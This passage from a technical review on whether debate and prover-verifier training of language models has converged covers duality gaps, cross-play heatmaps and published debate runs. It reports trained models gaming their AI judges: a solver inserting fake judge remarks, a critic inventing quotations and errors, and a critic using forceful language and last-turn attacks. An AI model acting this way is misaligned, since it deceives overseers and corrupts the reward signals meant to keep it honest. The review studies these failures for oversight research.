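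A developer can remove this bias by splitting the batch into two independent halves, computing a gradient from each, multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the products, as Gemp and colleagues do for their own loss. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the result equals the squared norm of the true gradient on average. A negative result means the batch is too small to detect the gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training methods by the ratio of noise to signal across independent batches, and *Drowning in Routine* (2026) measures a similar ratio for agents that act over many turns, so the necessary calculations are feasible for language models.

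A small gradient doesn't even show that the weights have stopped moving, because the optimizer can rescale it. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so if all the gradients shrink a hundredfold, the updates soon return to their old size. With exact gradients, Adam would take the rock player to paper in under 100 steps of 0.1 instead of 5,000. The eigenvalue test has the same limitation, because it applies to plain gradient steps.

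Many runs also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs move away from those of a reference model and adds its own gradient. In the xy game, suppose we add a penalty that pulls x towards 1 and y towards 0, with losses of (x − 1)²/2 and y²/2. Training settles at x = 0.5, y = 0.5, where the total gradient is zero. This is an equilibrium of the penalized game, but in the original game the gradient norm there is 0.71 and the duality gap is 1. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the players settle much closer to the original equilibrium, with a gap of about 0.11.

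### One set of weights in both roles

In the debate run of Kenton and colleagues, roughly half of each batch trains the shared model as Alice and the other half trains it as Bob, and both halves contribute to a single update. The gradient the software computes is therefore the sum of Alice's and Bob's gradients, which can be zero even when neither gradient is.

Suppose raising one weight makes the model more likely to declare a solution correct, which helps Alice and hurts Bob. If the two effects are equally strong, their gradients cancel and the weight doesn't change, though each role would benefit if the weight changed for that role only. In practice, the prompt specifies the model's role, and the model can learn through other weights to behave differently in each role, so complete cancellation across billions of weights is unlikely.

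A careless implementation can produce a small gradient even when training hasn't converged. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers a model whose single output receives a reward r as one player and −r as the other. If the training method, GRPO, normalizes both rewards in the same group, their contributions to the gradient cancel exactly at every step, whatever the model writes. Only the KL penalty still changes the weights, so the run would look converged from the start. This cancellation theorem doesn't apply to debate as Kenton and colleagues run it, since Alice's solution and Bob's critique are different texts.

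*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured the angle between the gradients of an attacker and a defender in safety training, using a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. On malicious prompts, the cosine over the shared weights was −0.005, about one standard error below zero, which doesn't establish a conflict between the roles. The measured gradients barely cancel, but the true gradients could still conflict strongly, because noise pulls the measured cosine toward zero. If the noise in the two roles is independent and its variance is 100 times the squared signal, a true cosine of −0.5 would also be measured as about −0.005.

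Shared training can also add noise when the roles have different win rates. Policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline, usually an average reward, before weighting each sample. Using one constant baseline for both roles does not change the average gradient, but it can make gradient estimates noisier. If Alice wins 80% of debates, the average squared weight on her samples is 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5 and 0.16 with her own baseline of 0.8. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses one baseline per role, but its argument that a shared baseline biases the gradient does not hold for a constant baseline.

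Kenton and colleagues warn that Alice and Bob may interfere with each other's learning, and cut the learning rate fourfold to keep training stable. Either strong rotation or noisy gradients would call for such a cut, and the paper doesn't report measurements that would distinguish them.

### What is still worth logging

Some gradient measurements remain useful for language models if the developer separates the quantities that a single norm mixes together:

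- **Each role's gradient, from two half-batches.** Alice's and Bob's samples are already separate, so this mainly takes extra memory. A clearly positive signal for either role shows that a small change to the weights would raise its reward, so the pair is not at a local equilibrium.
- **The reward gradient and the KL gradient.** If both are large and they cancel, the penalty is holding the players in place.
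- **Sudden spikes in the norm.** When Nie and colleagues trained a model with an effective batch of two, the norm jumped to as much as 93 times its usual level and training collapsed within 500 steps. They were not using self-play, but a spike is a useful alarm in any run.
- **The direction of travel between checkpoints.** Take the change in the weights over one interval and over the next, and compute the cosine between them. Steady movement gives a value near 1, and weights that jitter around a fixed point give about −0.5. A clean cycle gives −1 when the interval is half a lap, so it is worth trying several intervals.

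The last measurement uses only saved weights, so a developer can run it after training. But very different weights can produce the same policy, and a policy can cycle while its weights drift steadily in one direction, so cross-play is still the better test for a cycle.

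## Estimating the duality gap in neural networks

The gradient norm measures how steeply each player's payoff rises from its current weights, but not how far it could rise. The duality gap measures how much the two players could gain in total. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers studying generative adversarial networks developed ways to estimate it by briefly training a copy of each player. Their experiments show what this brief training can detect and why an estimate near zero is weak evidence of convergence.

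### Why GANs became the test bed

A GAN has two networks. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator looks at real and generated samples and outputs D, the probability that a sample is real. In the original version, both networks train on one payoff:

V = average of log D over real samples + average of log(1 − D) over generated samples

The discriminator is trained to raise V and the generator to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. If the generator reproduces the real data perfectly, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every input, and V is 2 log 0.5, about −1.39.

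GANs made a good test bed because researchers could see from the output whether training had worked, but could learn little from the loss curves. In one common failure, mode collapse, the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample in the data, such as a single digit. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* compares the losses of a GAN that converged, one that collapsed and one that diverged. In all three, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's rose. Existing image-quality scores relied on networks already trained to recognize images, so they did not suit sound, text or scientific data, whereas the duality gap can be estimated from the game alone.

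### Copy, train, subtract

Grnarova and colleagues estimate the gap at a checkpoint as follows:

1. Split the data into three parts, and train the GAN on the first.
2. Copy the discriminator. Train the copy on the second part of the data to raise V against the frozen generator.
3. Copy the generator. Train the copy on the second part to lower V against the frozen original discriminator.
4. On the third part, measure V for the new discriminator against the original generator, and V for the original discriminator against the new generator. Subtract the second figure from the first.

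Each copy trains for a fixed number of steps, between 150 and 1,000 in most of the experiments. On CIFAR10, estimating the duality gap took 27 seconds, compared with 120 seconds for the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for image quality.

They also prove that the true gap is at least as large as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated data, which is zero only when the two distributions match. A true gap of zero therefore means that the generator has learned the data distribution. An estimated gap, however, can fall below the divergence by as much as 2ε if each copy ends up to ε short of its best possible payoff.

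### Why the estimate is usually too low

Like any exploiter, a copy trained for a few hundred steps is usually weaker than the best possible opponent. An undertrained discriminator makes the first payoff too low and an undertrained generator makes the second too high, so both errors shrink the estimated gap.

The xy game shows how large the error can be. Suppose x and y must stay between −1 and 1, and the current players are at x = 0.5 and y = 0.3, where the true gap is 0.8. The table gives the estimate after different numbers of gradient steps of size 0.01. In the last column, the new maximizing player starts at −0.5 instead, and the new minimizing player at 0.5.

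| Steps for each new player | Starting from the current players | Starting elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | −0.37 |
| 100 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The true gap is never negative, but the estimate can be, because a new player that starts badly may still be worse than the current one when training stops. Grnarova and colleagues start each new player as a copy of the current one to speed up its training, which also mostly prevents negative estimates. Some experiments in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* still gave small negative values. This can happen when, for example, a copy overfits the second part of the data and does worse on the third.

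Estimating the duality gap with a few small gradient steps from the current weights can miss the same problems as the norm of the game gradient. One small step improves a player's payoff by about the step size times the squared norm of that player's gradient, so after a few steps the estimate is roughly proportional to the squared norm of the game gradient.

Grnarova and colleagues estimated the gap for five GANs after training the copies for 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 steps. For two collapsed GANs, the estimate rose from 10.8 to 13.7 and from 10.0 to 12.3. For the three good ones, it never exceeded 0.06. The five GANs ranked in the same order every time, so a fixed number of steps may be enough to compare models. But the estimates depend on how long the copies train, so a value such as 0.05 has no fixed meaning.

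### What the early curves separated

Their first experiments used clusters of points in a plane, so that they could count how many clusters the generator had learned. They compared stable runs with runs in which the generator kept switching between clusters.

| Data | Stable run: final gap (clusters covered) | Unstable run: final gap (clusters covered) |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of 8 clusters | 0.04 (8) | 13 (2) |
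| Spiral of 20 clusters | 0.14 (20) | 1.22 (1) |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 0.03 (25) | 12.09 (3) |

A gap of 13 indicates a problem with the discriminator in particular. V is a sum of logarithms of probabilities, so it can't exceed zero, and the second payoff must be −13 or lower. That happens only if the frozen discriminator is confidently wrong about some samples.

The trend of the duality gap alone does not reveal every failure. On handwritten digits, one generator settled on a single digit and never left it. Its gap was flat, as it would be after convergence, but stayed above zero. In another experiment, the gap of an unregularized GAN was small until about step 40,000 and then rose as the generator collapsed, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training. With regularization, the gap stayed near zero.

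The closest test to a language model used SeqGAN, which trains a generator of short sentences by reinforcement learning. The duality gap tracked two likelihood-based measures of text quality and indicated the same stopping time. SeqGAN is very small by current standards, and some of its sentences ended in nonsense.

### A small push before training

A copy that starts where its gradient is zero has nothing to follow, so it stays put and the estimate is zero, whether or not the players are at an equilibrium. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* demonstrates this in a game with two numbers, where x maximizes and y minimizes

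f(x, y) = e^(−0.01(x² + y²)) × ((0.3x² + y)² + (x + 0.5y²)²).

Near (0, 0), this is almost x² + y², so the player controlling x would gain by moving in either direction. But the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so the standard estimate there is 0.00. The proposed remedy adds a little random noise to each copy's weights before training it. With noise of at most 0.01, the estimate rises to 49.2.

The noise gets the copy unstuck, but the estimate is still biased downward. With y fixed at 0, the best choice of x is about 14, which gives a payoff of about 515, so the true gap is more than ten times the improved estimate.

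The paper's example of an equilibrium has a similar problem. At about (−12.4, −8.8), neither player gains from a small change, and the two methods estimate the gap as 0.001 and 0.002. But x could raise its payoff from 207 to 396 by switching to +12.4, so the true gap is at least 189. Both methods miss this because a copy that starts from the current weights, with or without a small push, finds only nearby improvements.

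The researchers then produced convergence, mode collapse and divergence in GANs by changing the learning rates and how often each network trained. On clustered points and several image datasets, both estimates were close to zero after convergence. In most collapsed and diverging runs, the standard estimate was also close to zero, but the version with noise was higher.

That result conflicts with the findings of Grnarova and colleagues, whose standard estimate detected both kinds of collapse. This is probably because their unstable runs were still changing, so the copies had gradients to follow. But the estimate also detected collapse in their digit generator, which had settled, so its success may depend on the details of the run.

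In the image experiments, however, the noise was usually larger for diverging runs (0.05 to 0.5) than for converged ones (0.01 for most). More noise raises the estimate even after convergence, so part of the difference in the estimates may come from the noise. A separate test on the ring of clusters varied the noise for all three outcomes. The estimate rose much more steeply for the collapsed and diverging runs than for the converged ones, which supports the method.

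### Letting the discriminator respond

The ordinary gap can also make a successful run look like a failure, because a GAN can produce good images without being at a Nash equilibrium. Berard and colleagues reached this conclusion from the curvature of the losses. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, later trained a GAN until its images looked good, then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. The generator's loss fell, which showed that the players had not been at a Nash equilibrium, but the images got worse.

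The proximal duality gap lets the discriminator adapt when the generator changes, with a penalty of λ times the squared distance between the old and new discriminators. A very large λ keeps the discriminator in place, so the measure reduces to the ordinary gap. When λ is zero, the discriminator can respond freely, and the proximal gap is zero only at a Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator as leader.

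For the payoff 3xy − x²/2 − y² from the section on gradient norms, with x between −1 and 1, the choice of λ determines whether the proximal gap at (0, 0) is zero. The minimizing player x gains 0.5 by moving to 1 if y stays put, so the ordinary gap is 0.5. If y can respond with a penalty of λ times its squared movement, the payoff at x = 1, minus the penalty, becomes 9/(4(1 + λ)) − 0.5 after y's best response. This is positive for λ below 3.5, so x does better to stay at 0 and the proximal gap is zero. At λ = 8, the proximal gap is 0.25.

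Sidheekh and colleagues trained two types of GAN on three image datasets, using λ = 0.1. The proximal gap settled near zero as the images improved, while the ordinary gap did not track this improvement. Across the six combinations, the proximal gap's correlation with FID over training ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, compared with 0.21 to 0.85 for the ordinary gap. They also increased the number of discriminator updates per generator update on handwritten digits until training diverged, and the proximal gap rose.

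This method requires a second layer of training. Each step of the copied generator takes about 20 discriminator steps at λ = 0.1, and more as λ shrinks. At λ = 0, the second payoff is the best worst-case value any generator can achieve, so computing it exactly would require solving the game.

For oversight, a small λ would suit the prover-verifier game, where the verifier is the leader. In debate, a small λ could let a pair of debaters pass as converged even though one of them could still gain by changing its policy.

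### Preference training as a game

Most recent work applying duality gaps to language models concerns training on human preferences. The usual method gives every answer a single score, which assumes that preferences are transitive. An alternative treats training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the payoff is the probability that people prefer the first answer. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other.

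Since both players face the same game, one best response is enough to find the gap. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the fact that half the gap equals the best rival's win rate minus one half. If the best rival wins 60% of comparisons, the gap is 0.2. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) and, for image generators, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) also use the duality gap to define closeness to equilibrium.

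Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, prove that in a game with a KL penalty, the duality gap shrinks for the final policy, not just for the average of all policies. In simulations with few possible answers, the measured gap fell steadily, as the theorem predicts. But the time the theorem's bound takes to halve grows in proportion to the number of possible answers. With ten answers and a penalty weight of 0.01, it is about 1,460 steps at the largest step size the theorem allows. A language model can write so many different texts that the guarantee has no practical value for it.

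When Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, they measured win rates instead of the gap, using a second copy of Gemma trained on preference data as the judge. EGPO's best checkpoint won 77.4% of comparisons against the starting model, and its two selected checkpoints beat every checkpoint from the five rival methods, though some only narrowly. These results show that EGPO did better than the alternatives, but they are weak evidence about the gap because none of the rivals was trained specifically to beat EGPO.

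They also conclude that the judge's preferences are non-transitive, because one method, MPO, beat another, Nash-MD, directly but won less often against the starting model than Nash-MD did. However, both methods beat the starting model, so these results contain no cycle, even though the margins don't fit a single scale.

Other recent guarantees also stop short of what a developer would deploy:

- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse a method much like a GAN, in which a language model learns to imitate expert answers while a reward player learns to tell the two apart. They define the gap for the average policy over all rounds, but their algorithm returns the last one.
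- *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that an expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but only if the same prompts come up often. In real training they rarely do, so the practical method alternates best responses trained by reinforcement learning instead.
- *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) has a similar bound and acknowledges that it does not strictly apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

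A more practical approach is to shrink the game. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) restricts the policy to N sampled answers to a single prompt and proves that the gap is then at most 5εC, where ε reflects errors in the estimated preferences and C is a constant that depends on the prompt. The required N grows with C. With ε = 0.01 and C = 10, about 212 samples are enough, but the bound is 0.5, which would still allow a rival to win 75% of comparisons. The method guarantees little unless the preference estimates are very accurate or C is small.

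### Keeping the best responses between tests

Training new copies at every checkpoint discards what the previous copies learned. Martin and Sandholm instead keep the best responses and train them alongside the players. Their first method trains a network that takes a player's strategy as input and outputs a reply. Their second method keeps ten candidate replies for each player and uses whichever currently does best. All ten keep learning, with more weight on the better ones, so that one strong candidate doesn't stop the rest from improving.

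The players then learn to reduce the gain from these replies. This stops the cycling in the xy game, and the methods outperformed earlier ones on small GANs. The largest GAN tested generated handwritten digits and had 256 units in its hidden layer. The first approach would be impractical for a language model because it would take billions of weights as input, but a developer could keep ten small adapters as rival critics.

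A developer would still need a new exploiter to check the result, because the players may have learned to beat only the replies they trained against, as the Go defenders did.

### What changes when the players write text

In an image GAN, a small change to the generator's weights changes each picture slightly, and the discriminator's gradient shows which changes would help. A text generator picks one word at a time, and a small change in its probabilities either leaves the chosen word the same or replaces it with a different one. The payoff of a finished text therefore has no useful gradient with respect to the words, so each inner optimization becomes a reinforcement-learning run in which the copy of the generator tries many texts and makes the ones that score well more likely.

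In a prover-verifier game, estimating the two halves of the duality gap takes different training methods. A verifier only scores finished texts, so a developer can store the current prover's solutions and train a copy of the verifier on them by ordinary supervised learning. A copy of the prover needs reinforcement learning because it has to write the solutions. In debate, both players write, so estimating either half requires reinforcement learning.

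A few hundred steps may then be far too few. Kirchner and colleagues gave each attacker up to 8,000 steps, and many still failed to fool the verifier. A 400-step test of the same verifiers might have given an estimated gap near zero whether or not they were sound. The copies also start with the current policy's habits, as does any exploiter initialized from the same weights.

Random noise on the weights is unlikely to solve this. Some of the GAN experiments used noise about twice as large as the typical spread of the weights, and noise that large would probably leave a language model unable to write sentences. A developer could instead vary the copies' behaviour by raising the sampling temperature, starting some copies from earlier checkpoints, or prompting them to try different kinds of attack.

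The three-way split of the data carries over directly, and so does the practice of comparing checkpoints after the same number of inner steps.

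## What published debate training runs show

Few teams have trained language models to debate, and none has applied the full set of diagnostics from the previous sections. Most measured whether the debaters won more often and whether the judge's verdicts became more accurate. A team at Google DeepMind also looked for signs that its two players had stopped improving.

### Google DeepMind's run on competition mathematics

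In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The same model played Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticizes it. Each player could reason privately before writing the text that the other player and the judge saw. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the players for most of the run.

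Two single-player runs served as comparisons for debate. In the baseline, the judge scored Alice's solution without hearing from a critic. In the other, a program checked Alice's final answer against the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit on what the judge-based runs could achieve.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The difference between debate and the baseline is small, and the figures pool four debate runs and three baseline runs. The estimated probability that debate is better is 99.87%, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is overconfident because it assumes several attempts at the same problem are independent.

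They put more weight on what happened after the peak. The baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Alice had learned to insert remarks written as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The debate run's accuracy stayed near its peak.

### Reading the heatmap

Kenton and colleagues plotted a cross-play heatmap to find out when the players stopped learning in the debate run with a 100-word limit on critiques. Each Alice checkpoint played against Bob checkpoints from the same point in training, from 5% of the run earlier and from 5% later.

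Later versions of Alice won more often against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training. A fixed Alice won less often against later versions of Bob until about 25% of the way through. After those points, neither player improved consistently. Accuracy on held-out problems also levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. They conclude only that Alice and Bob "may have stopped improving".

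The heatmap gives good evidence about the first part of the run, where both players were clearly improving. It gives less evidence about the rest because it compares only neighbouring checkpoints. If the checkpoints are 5% apart, the heatmap covers 61 of the 441 possible pairings between 21 checkpoints.

The disc game suggests which cycles such a narrow band would miss. As players circle its centre, a newer player's advantage over an older one is largest when the two are a quarter of a lap apart and zero when they are half a lap apart.

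| Length of one lap | Distance covered in 5% of the run | Share of the largest advantage visible at that distance | What the band would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the run | Half a lap | None | A plateau |
| 40% of the run | An eighth of a lap | 71% | Steady progress |
| The whole run | A twentieth of a lap | 31% | Slow progress, or a plateau if the results are noisy |

A strong cycle that repeated every 40% of the run would have looked like continuous progress. The heatmap shows no such progress in the later part of the run, which is some evidence against a cycle of that kind but doesn't rule out slower or weaker ones. If a checkpoint beats one from a quarter of a cycle earlier by 10 percentage points, a cycle as long as the run would show an advantage of about 3 points in the band. Detecting that at two standard errors takes about 1,100 debates per pairing.

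The missing comparison would take fairly little compute. Saving Alice and Bob at 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 100% of the run and playing every Alice against every Bob gives 25 pairings, enough to check whether the final players lose to those from the start of the plateau.

### What the plateau could still be

Even a complete matrix could not show whether a run had converged or stalled. That would have required an exploiter, such as a new Bob trained against the final Alice, and Kenton and colleagues did not train one.

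They did run a related experiment to find out why Bob's reward levelled off so early. They froze a set of solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained Bob with the answer key under two different rewards:

- When Bob earned reward for saying correctly whether a solution was right, he learned to do it reasonably well, so he had the ability to recognize wrong answers.
- When Bob earned reward for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that it rarely changed its mind.

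This doesn't measure Alice's exploitability, because the solutions didn't come from the trained Alice and Bob was rewarded for the truth instead of for winning. But it makes a stall plausible. If a noisy judge slows learning this much even when Bob has the answer key, his plateau in the debate run may also reflect slow learning rather than the best critique available.

Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate fourfold in the debate runs to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so each training step changed Alice less than it would have in the baseline. If judge exploitation developed four times more slowly at a quarter of the learning rate, the level that the baseline reached 30% of the way through its run would appear in debate at 120%, after training had ended.

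This calculation is crude, and the higher peak accuracy suggests that debate did more than slow Alice down. But a baseline at the lower learning rate, or a debate run several times as long, would show how much of the stability comes from the critic. A low learning rate also makes neighbouring checkpoints more alike, so a heatmap that compares only neighbours looks flatter.

The decline in the judge's reliability suggests that the players were still changing. Kenton and colleagues found that reliability declined at similar rates in the standard debate setup and one other, and much more slowly than in the baseline. But the judge's weights never changed, so a lasting decline must come from changes in what Alice and Bob wrote.

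### Stable play and honest play

Even if an exploiter had failed and the plateau really was an equilibrium, it would be an equilibrium of the game the judge scores. If the judge has a weakness, the players can converge on using it.

That is roughly what happened in the early runs, which had no limit on the length of Bob's critiques. He won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post about the study that accuracy collapsed in these runs, probably because Alice lost whether or not her answer was right, so her reward no longer favoured right answers.

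Such a run might well have passed a perfect convergence test, because Bob had little left to gain and Alice may have had no better reply. The game had settled on a bad outcome, and to fix this Kenton and colleagues changed its rules, setting limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing longer critiques.

To detect this kind of failure, one has to compare the judge's verdicts with the truth. The study uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. With TP and TN for the correct acceptances and rejections, and FP and FN for the wrong ones,

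MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The following made-up example has 100 solutions, of which 75 are right.

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's win rate | Verdicts that are correct | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 80% | 85% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by Alice | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 96% | 77% | 0.24 |
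| Fooled by Bob | 15 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 17% | 38% | 0.14 |

When Alice fools the judge, the judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, because most of her solutions are right anyway, but the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls by more than half. The MCC also falls when Bob fools the judge, which is why the researchers prefer it to accuracy.

In the runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but held up for much longer in debate. Together with the accuracy figures, this is good evidence that debate kept Alice's solutions honest for longer, at least for the length of these runs. This evidence depends on having an answer key.

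Bob's play was less reassuring. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. Sometimes he pointed to a step that Alice had skipped, and sometimes he complained about ambiguous wording in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. According to the blog post, he also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must rule against Alice.

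One version of Bob's prompt told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Both versions produced the same behaviour, since Bob's reward is 1 minus Alice's and conceding means he loses the debate.

The DeepMind team considers it acceptable for Bob to lie. It would deploy only Alice's first answer, and it compares Bob to a defence attorney, whose job is to argue his side as strongly as possible. On this view, the property to check is whether Alice answers correctly when she expects the strongest available attack.

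The argument works only if the judge can tell good attacks from bad ones. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to the critique made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, which was already reliable.

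The word limit also has a drawback, because a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. With 150 words, the loosest limit, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. The limit is therefore one of the rules that determine the equilibrium, and results at 100 words don't show how players would behave at 500.

### Starting the players somewhere else

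Another of the study's experiments amounts to a convergence test, although Kenton and colleagues ran it for a different reason. They told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, and in some runs also told Bob to push the judge toward the wrong verdict. Alice's accuracy started much lower than in the runs with normal prompts, but it rose with training to about the same peak, and Alice ended up ignoring the instruction.

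When runs from different starting points reach the same result, that result is less likely to depend on where training began. This is a weak test because the runs started from the same weights and differed only in their prompts.

With the weakened judge, Alice's peak accuracy was about the same whether or not the prompts told both players to mislead, but the judge did worse with the misleading prompts. Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors despite training.

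Two such runs might both be at an equilibrium. But all equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoff, and the DeepMind game is close to zero-sum once the penalties are small. A developer could therefore compare where Alice's reward levels off in runs with different prompts. If the levels differ by more than the noise, at least one run has not reached equilibrium.

The amount of training data can also matter. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the problems, the answer-key run overfitted, earning much more reward on its training problems than on held-out ones. The gap was smaller in the baseline run, where the judge supplied the reward. They suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, an exploiter trained on a modest number of problems should find attacks that also work on new ones, which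 would make the missing test more practical.

### A judge that failed late in training

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent project in which another team trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticize solutions to easier competition problems. The main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The debaters could already solve most of the problems, so Kenton and colleagues believe the team limited them to 768 tokens of reasoning to leave room for improvement.

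The accuracy of the proposed solutions rose throughout the 100-step run and ended above that of a baseline without a critic. In the version where the proposer replied and the critic gave a second critique, however, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after step 50, mainly because the judge began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic terms. It sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

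This run suggests that steady behaviour over the first half of a run is weak evidence about the second half, because a critic may need that long to discover that forceful language can sway the judge. Different measurements can also give conflicting results. The judge became less reliable while the proposer's answers kept improving, the opposite of the collapse in the DeepMind runs without word limits. This is possibly because the judge still rejected right answers a little less often than wrong ones, which would be enough to reward the proposer for being right.

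The team reports these results for a single random seed and calls them signs of life. It did not play checkpoints against each other or train an exploiter, so the run can't show whether the game was converging, though the drop in the judge's reliability suggests it was not.

Published results leave open whether the critic needs to learn. In the DeepMind study, preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the baseline. But Arcadia Alignment, a research group that optimized debaters by selecting among sampled texts instead of training them, found that optimizing the critic added almost nothing.

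### A prover that hardly moved

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate, the subject of the theorems behind the safety case, to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw somewhere that nobody can find it. It works as follows:

1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken.
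4. The debate continues on that subclaim until it is simple enough for a trusted checker to settle.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game, using answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages as the claims. The prover and estimator started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights, and larger language models acted as the checker. After every batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). They updated the prover with reinforcement learning only after every fifth batch.

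Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, whether or not the claims are true. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Models with three and eight billion weights did no better, though the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

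The most informative diagnostic was the prover's KL divergence from its starting model, which stayed almost flat throughout training. Guan and Hou conclude that freezing the prover would probably have given much the same results. The run had stalled, in the sense used earlier. The prover's curves would have been just as flat if its policy had started at an equilibrium, but the reward and the transcripts show that it had not.

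Guan and Hou draw a broader conclusion from this. They list the assumptions of the theory and the way each broke down in their runs:

| The theory assumes | In training |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities match the truth | They showed no consistent improvement |
| Small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't overturn the main claim | Subclaims drifted away from the claim they should support |
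| Each player comes close to a best response | The prover barely changed |
| The checker is reliable | Its verdicts were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

They argue that the mismatch is structural, so that incentives which work at an equilibrium don't lead gradient-based training to that equilibrium.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that agents converge to degenerate strategies, but their measurements fit a prover that never left its starting point. The prover was updated once every five iterations for 100 iterations, which gave it about 20 rounds of updates, compared with up to 4,000 steps per round in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game. The results therefore don't show where longer training would lead, or that a larger model would fail in the same way. Guan and Hou name small models, shallow debates and noisy labels as likely causes of the failure.

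The results show that a game with good equilibria can give its players almost nothing to learn from. If the checker's labels are noisy, the estimator can't learn good probabilities, and the prover then gets no clear reward for finding the estimator's mistakes. Guan and Hou propose fixing these problems in order, first checking that the labels are stable and then training the estimator before the prover starts. They would then test a frozen estimator and resume joint training. Training a prover against the frozen estimator would also be an exploiter test, because it would show whether the prover can find errors when the estimator isn't changing.

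### Earlier runs that measured skill

Before 2026, researchers mostly studied whether training makes debaters more persuasive and whether more persuasive debaters help the judge. They played checkpoints against each other to measure skill rather than convergence.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama3-8B to debate questions about short stories. Each debater defended an assigned answer and could read the story, while the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations. The judge was a GPT-4 Turbo model the researchers had fine-tuned on earlier debates and then left unchanged.

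The training used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two texts. To produce the examples, the debater debated itself and wrote two speeches at each turn. Each speech received a score based on how confident the judge was in that speech's side at the end of the debate.

To compare checkpoints, they ran a round-robin tournament in which every pair debated each question twice, swapping sides. They converted the results into Elo ratings and then into a predicted win rate against the average checkpoint, which rose from 31% for the starting model to 67% for the fully trained one. The fully trained model beat the starting model in 82.5% of the debates between them, close to the roughly 82% that the ratings predict. This agreement is only weak evidence that the checkpoints have a clear order, because the ratings were fitted to results that include this match.

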